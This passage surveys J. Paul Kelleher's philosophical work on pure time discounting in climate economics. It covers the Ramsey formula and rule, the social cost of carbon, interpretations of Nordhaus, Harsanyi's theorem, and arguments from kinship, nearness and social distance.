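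The volcano example gives the claim some support, because it suggests one reason why it is hard to turn rights, or a permission to favour oneself, into a value of ρ. A single yearly rate that blocks an excessive sacrifice in one case also blocks a trivial one in another, because it depends on dates and not on how much people give up. But this may be a fault of ρ rather than of economics in general. An economist could write a more complicated function with a limit on sacrifice, and it would then be harder to say that economic methods can deal only with goodness. To defend the closing argument, one would have to show that no such function could represent these rights and permissions, or that economists should not build one.

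If they did show this, people alive now would not automatically have to accept Prevention. An economist who sets ρ at zero would report that Prevention leads to the better outcome if enough generations follow. The government would still have to decide whether it may take 40% of people's consumption to achieve that outcome, and it could refuse for agent-relative reasons.

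## Kelleher's later work and the wider debate

The closing argument of the 2017 article depends on what economists can properly use a V-function for. Kelleher has returned to this question several times, mostly in work on the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the harm from emitting one extra ton of carbon dioxide. He has distinguished more sharply between ranking outcomes and choosing policies, and he has identified a use of the same mathematics that involves no moral ranking.

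*Discounting Well-Being*, an undated conference abstract by Kelleher, also distinguishes discounting in judgements of what is good from discounting in judgements of what ought to be done. Kelleher takes this basic distinction from Broome but thinks Broome misapplies it by reading Arrow and Parfit as holding that later well-being is less good. On Kelleher's reading, both accept discounting only in judgements of what ought to be done. This fits Arrow, who called ethical obligation agent-relative. Parfit is a more surprising case because he is one of the best-known critics of discounting, but he did allow that people may owe more to their closer descendants.

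### From a ranking to a policy

Kelleher, in *The Social Cost of Carbon from Theory to Trump*, a book chapter from 2018, points out that economists often use the name "Ramsey rule" for two different equations. He would call the first one the Ramsey formula. It is the familiar δ = η·g + ρ. The second, which he would call the Ramsey rule, has the return on capital, r, on the left:

r = η·g + ρ

The formula holds along any path because it only describes the relative value that V assigns to consumption now and later. The rule holds along the path that V ranks highest, so a society has reason to satisfy it only if V's ranking determines what the society should do.

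Suppose ρ is 1%, η is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year, so that δ is 5%. If capital earns 7%, a dollar saved today yields $1.07 next year, when $1.05 would be enough to keep V's score unchanged, so saving more raises the score. As people save more, the return on capital tends to fall and consumption tends to grow faster, which raises δ, until the return equals δ and the rule holds. But a society that also limits how much it may ask of people alive now could stop increasing its saving while capital still earns 7%. The formula for δ would still be true of that society's V-function, but the rule would not hold.

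Kelleher cites David Pearce, Edward Barbier and Anil Markandya as economists who accept the formula without the rule. They base ρ on how people today favour earlier utility within their own lives, which gives a positive rate. But they would first decide what rights future generations have, then look for the highest-scoring path that respects those rights. A positive ρ does less harm in this scheme because rights outside the V-function protect later people. A limit on sacrifice would protect people alive now in the same way.

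In Kelleher's experience, most climate economists want a V-function whose top-ranked path they can simply recommend. He stresses that nothing in economics requires this. Even Stern, who said that his V-function left out rights and justice, concluded that "prompt and strong action is clearly warranted". Kelleher does not reject that conclusion, but it needs the further premise that the considerations Stern left out do not outweigh the ones he included. Stern could probably defend this premise, since reasons against harming people would also support cutting emissions.

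The scope of the ranking also affects the social cost of carbon. To calculate it, an economist divides the fall in V from one extra ton of emissions by the fall in V from one dollar less of consumption today. If a ton does $1,000 of damage a century from now, with η at 2 and growth at 2%, the social cost is about $19 with ρ at zero and $7 with ρ at 1%. An economist who ranks paths by goodness and one who ranks them by everything relevant to policy could report these two figures without disagreeing. Kelleher therefore thinks it could be a serious mistake to speak of "the" social cost of carbon.

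### Nordhaus and the missing market

Nordhaus takes his discount rates from market returns, and for decades philosophers have criticised him for treating future people unfairly. Kelleher has come to think that many of these criticisms may not apply to Nordhaus's approach.

He first suggested this in another 2017 paper, *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, which develops an idea from the economists Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams. On their reading, Nordhaus is looking for potential Pareto improvements, which are changes whose winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Kelleher finds some support for this reading in Nordhaus's review of Stern. There, Nordhaus describes a scheme in which people today cut emissions, borrow enough to compensate themselves, and pass the debt on to later generations, who still gain overall.

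Kelleher had a low opinion of the approach itself. Compensation that nobody pays does not help the losers. The usual test, which compares what winners would pay with what losers would accept, can also approve a policy whose winners could not compensate the losers. Sometimes both a change and its reversal count as potential improvements.

In the draft chapter *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, Kelleher (2024) reads Nordhaus more charitably, placing him in general equilibrium theory, which studies market outcomes across a whole economy. The theory's only standard of success is Pareto efficiency. An outcome is efficient if there is no feasible alternative that someone prefers and nobody disprefers. Applying this standard does not require weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

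Greenhouse gas emissions make the economy inefficient because people in the future cannot pay people today to emit less. Suppose avoiding a ton of emissions today is worth $100 to people living in fifty years, and the emitter would give up the ton for $10. With interest at 4%, the emitter could borrow $12, refrain from emitting, and leave those later people a debt that grows to about $85. The emitter would be $2 better off and the later people $15 better off.

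To see whether such a bargain is possible, an economist discounts the $100 at the interest rate and gets about $14 today, which is more than the $10 the emitter wants. The calculation uses the interest rate because the debt grows at that rate. It does not assume that later people's utility counts for less. If no market for such bargains exists, a tax equal to the discounted harm can give emitters the same incentive. Strictly, the economist must use the harm and interest rates that would exist in the efficient outcome, not today's.

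A function that looks like a discounted V-function enters at the next step. Suppose people care about their children less than about themselves, and about their grandchildren less again, with their concern falling at a constant rate θ (theta). With some further assumptions, a theorem says that every efficient path maximises a sum of this form:

W = N₀·u(c₀) + N₁·u(c₁)/(1+θ) + N₂·u(c₂)/(1+θ)² + …

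N is the number of people alive in each period. The expression has the same form as a V-function with a positive ρ but a different purpose. A V-function scores paths to show which are better, or which ones people ought to choose. W only identifies a particular efficient path, much as coordinates identify a place on a map, and a higher W score has no moral meaning. Likewise, θ describes how much people care about their descendants, whereas ρ is a judgement about how much later utility should count. Nordhaus's comparison between a society and a family fits this reading well.

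To find θ, Nordhaus assumes that the real economy, though inefficient, also maximises W under the constraint that nobody may cut emissions. The Ramsey rule then connects θ with market data. If capital earns 5% and consumption grows by 2%, an η of 2 gives a θ of 1%, and an η of 1 gives a θ of 3%. Both pairs fit the data, so Nordhaus has to choose one of the numbers on other grounds. He then removes the constraint on cutting emissions, uses his model to find the path that maximises W, and calculates the corresponding tax.

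If this is what Nordhaus is doing, a philosopher who insists that future people's utility counts equally does not contradict him. Kelleher puts the reading conditionally, and the evidence is mixed. *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize Awarded to William Nordhaus* (Kelleher 2019) quotes Nordhaus as calling his model "an algorithm for finding the outcome of efficient competitive markets". Nordhaus also wrote that without stronger ethical assumptions its "optimal" outcome had no compelling normative properties. But elsewhere he freely calls the same outcome optimal and economically desirable. Kelleher argues in the essay that Nordhaus has not justified these terms, since many paths are efficient and efficiency alone gives no basis for choosing between them.

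On the general equilibrium reading, Nordhaus faces a different moral problem. He aims for the efficient path that would result if people today had the right to pollute as much as they liked and kept their present share of wealth. If later people had a right to a stable climate instead, people today would have to pay them for permission to emit, and a different path would result. Kelleher says that Nordhaus never really defends his choice. Nordhaus also recommends the tax without the loan. In the example, the emitter would then lose something worth $10 and receive nothing, while later people gained $100. That may well be fair, but it is no longer a bargain both sides would accept.

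The 2024 chapter still rejects the potential compensation test, but treats it as a separate framework from Nordhaus's. Kelleher therefore now interprets Nordhaus as using an approach he considers coherent, though its goal still needs a defence, rather than one he considers badly founded.

This also limits what the closing argument of the 2017 article could prove, since that argument is about how economists should rank paths. An economist who uses W to locate a market outcome is not ranking paths, so the argument might not rule out a positive θ even if it is sound. But the economist would still need a moral argument to recommend that outcome. Kelleher and Wagner (2018) similarly say that analyses that choose parameters without moral reasoning can inform policy choices but not determine them.

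### The 2025 book and Harsanyi's theorem

*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Kelleher 2025) brings this work together and distinguishes four concepts of the social cost of carbon. Some belong to social choice theory, which ranks outcomes, and the others to general equilibrium theory. Kelleher argues that none can capture every ethical consideration relevant to climate policy, but that governments can and should use some of them anyway.

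Chapter 5 is titled "Normative Abridgement and Pure Time Discounting". In a short account of the book, published in Zeringue's (2025) blog post *J. Paul Kelleher's "The Social Cost of Carbon"*, Kelleher mentions the chapter's long discussion of pure time discounting in climate economics and in welfare economics generally, but does not say whether the chapter defends a positive ρ. He says the book as a whole argues that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi is the proper foundation for evaluative climate economics.

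Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is about choices under risk. It assumes that each person's ranking of risky options and society's ranking all follow the standard axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes a Pareto condition, which requires, among other things, that if two options are equally good for everyone, they are equally good for society. It follows that society's score must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

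Suppose Ann lives now and Bea lives a century from now. One policy gives each of them 5 units of utility. Under another, a coin toss decides which of them gets 10 units and which gets nothing. Both women can expect 5 units either way, so society must be indifferent between the policies. The score for 5 units each must therefore equal the average of the scores for the two results of the coin toss. Adding up the square roots of their utilities, which would favour equal shares, fails this test because it gives 4.5 for the first policy and an average of 3.2 for the second. Adding up the utilities themselves passes because it gives 10 for both policies.

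A discounted sum does too. With ρ at 1%, Bea's utility has a weight of about 0.37, and both policies score 6.85. The theorem requires economists to add up utilities, but they need a separate principle of impartiality to justify weighting everyone equally. Kelleher's support for the theorem therefore does not commit him to a ρ of zero.

The theorem does fit a goodness ordering better than a Dasgupta-Koopmans ordering. Suppose six people do not know which of them will be the healthy visitor to the surgeon's hospital and which five will need organs. Each has a five-in-six chance of survival if the surgeon kills the visitor, and a one-in-six chance otherwise. The Pareto condition therefore favours the killing. An economist who wants the ranking to reflect the surgeon's reason not to kill would have to drop the condition in such cases, and the theorem would no longer apply.

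### Responses to the article

The 2017 article has received little direct discussion, and nobody seems to have published a full reply to it. Several works cite Kelleher in passing. Eden (2023), an economist, cites the article in an *Econometrica* footnote on the social discount rate. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosophers' Guide to Discounting*, lists one of Kelleher's 2017 papers among helpful surveys.

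Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, cite three of Kelleher's works but do not discuss the distinction between the two orderings. They examine 515 studies that estimate the social cost of carbon and find that nearly half of the recent ones use a single discount rate. They explain a positive ρ as the assumption that present utility is intrinsically more valuable. They also report Arrow's worry that setting ρ to zero would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. The distinction would have been useful here, because someone can share Arrow's worry without thinking that present utility is more valuable.

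The two discounting articles that appeared alongside Kelleher's address the same question and are more companions to it than responses. Greaves begins her survey by placing the standard approach among ethical theories. Her main arguments for a zero rate concern the goodness of outcomes, a point on which Kelleher agrees with her.

Tarsney's *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* poses a greater difficulty for Kelleher. Tarsney considers ethical arguments for pure time preference and economic arguments that treat time as a stand-in for growth, and concludes that in climate policy a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for the moral considerations it is supposed to represent. Widening the scope of the ranking does not avoid this objection, because ρ would then have to represent even more considerations, including how much people may favour themselves.

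### Kinship, nearness and social distance

A few philosophers have tried to provide a positive reason to give later people less weight, which Kelleher's article does not offer. Parfit considered one such reason in *Reasons and Persons*. Most people think they owe more to their children than to strangers, and perhaps more to their children than to their grandchildren. If this concern halved with each thirty-year generation, it would correspond to a ρ of about 2.3%.

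Parfit accepted that special relations of this kind can matter, but he thought they could not support an ordinary discount rate. He wanted a lower limit on the weight, and he thought that special relations make no difference to grave harms. A government may spend more on its own citizens' welfare than on foreigners', but it may not move its nuclear tests abroad so that the fallout kills foreigners instead. Parfit took the same view of harms to remote generations. This is a serious objection to discounting climate damage, because emitters largely cause that damage.

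Mogensen, who discusses Kelleher's article, replies to Parfit and defends what he calls discounting for kinship. On this view, agent-relative reasons to favour closer generations can justify a positive ρ. The argument depends on Kelleher's distinction, or something like it, because a goodness ordering leaves out such reasons.

Mogensen concedes that the approach seems to have several limitations. For example, a Norwegian is no more closely related to a stranger in Bangladesh in 2050 than to one in 2150, so kinship gives her no reason to prefer the earlier stranger. Mogensen argues that the limitations largely disappear when a decision concerns the global community as a whole, as in climate policy, because the later people it affects are then the descendants of the people who make it.

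It is less clear that later generations' weight would keep falling, at least if kinship means family descent. A child has two parents who each give the child half weight, and a grandchild has four grandparents who each give a quarter, so the total is one in both cases. Each further step back doubles the number of ancestors and halves the concern of each. If society added up its members' concern for their own descendants, all later generations would get the same weight. To get a falling weight, Mogensen would need the relationship between whole generations to be more than the sum of these family ties.

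Lloyd, who also discusses Kelleher's view, argues that nearness in time itself strengthens some moral duties, much as special relationships do. This would give the Norwegian a stronger duty to the stranger in 2050 than to the one in 2150. Because the argument does not rely on kinship, it avoids the problem of adding up family ties, but it directly conflicts with Rawls's claim that position in time alone should carry no weight. Lloyd's view is about duties, so it belongs in a Dasgupta-Koopmans ordering.

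Preston Greene, another philosopher, addresses the same question but thinks the focus on time is a mistake. He argues that people who seem to care less about future generations are socially biased, not time-biased. They care less about people who are socially distant from them, and future people usually are. Greene also thinks that social bias justifies discounting better than time bias does, and that economists can now measure it well enough to use in their calculations.

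Time bias and social bias can have opposite effects. Social bias, but not time bias, explains why a woman may care more about a great-grandchild who will be alive in 2100 than about a stranger alive today. Social bias could also explain why people in the survey Arrow cited saw little difference between returns one and two centuries away, since both would go to strangers.

Social distance is always distance from somebody, so a discount for it does not belong in a goodness ordering. Kelleher's distinction therefore allows Greene's proposal outside that ordering, but a government that adopted it would have trouble applying it only to future people. Many people alive today are also socially distant from the citizens of rich countries. If social distance justifies giving less weight to people in 2100, it would seem to justify giving less weight to poor people abroad now, which many supporters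 of the discount on future people would reject.
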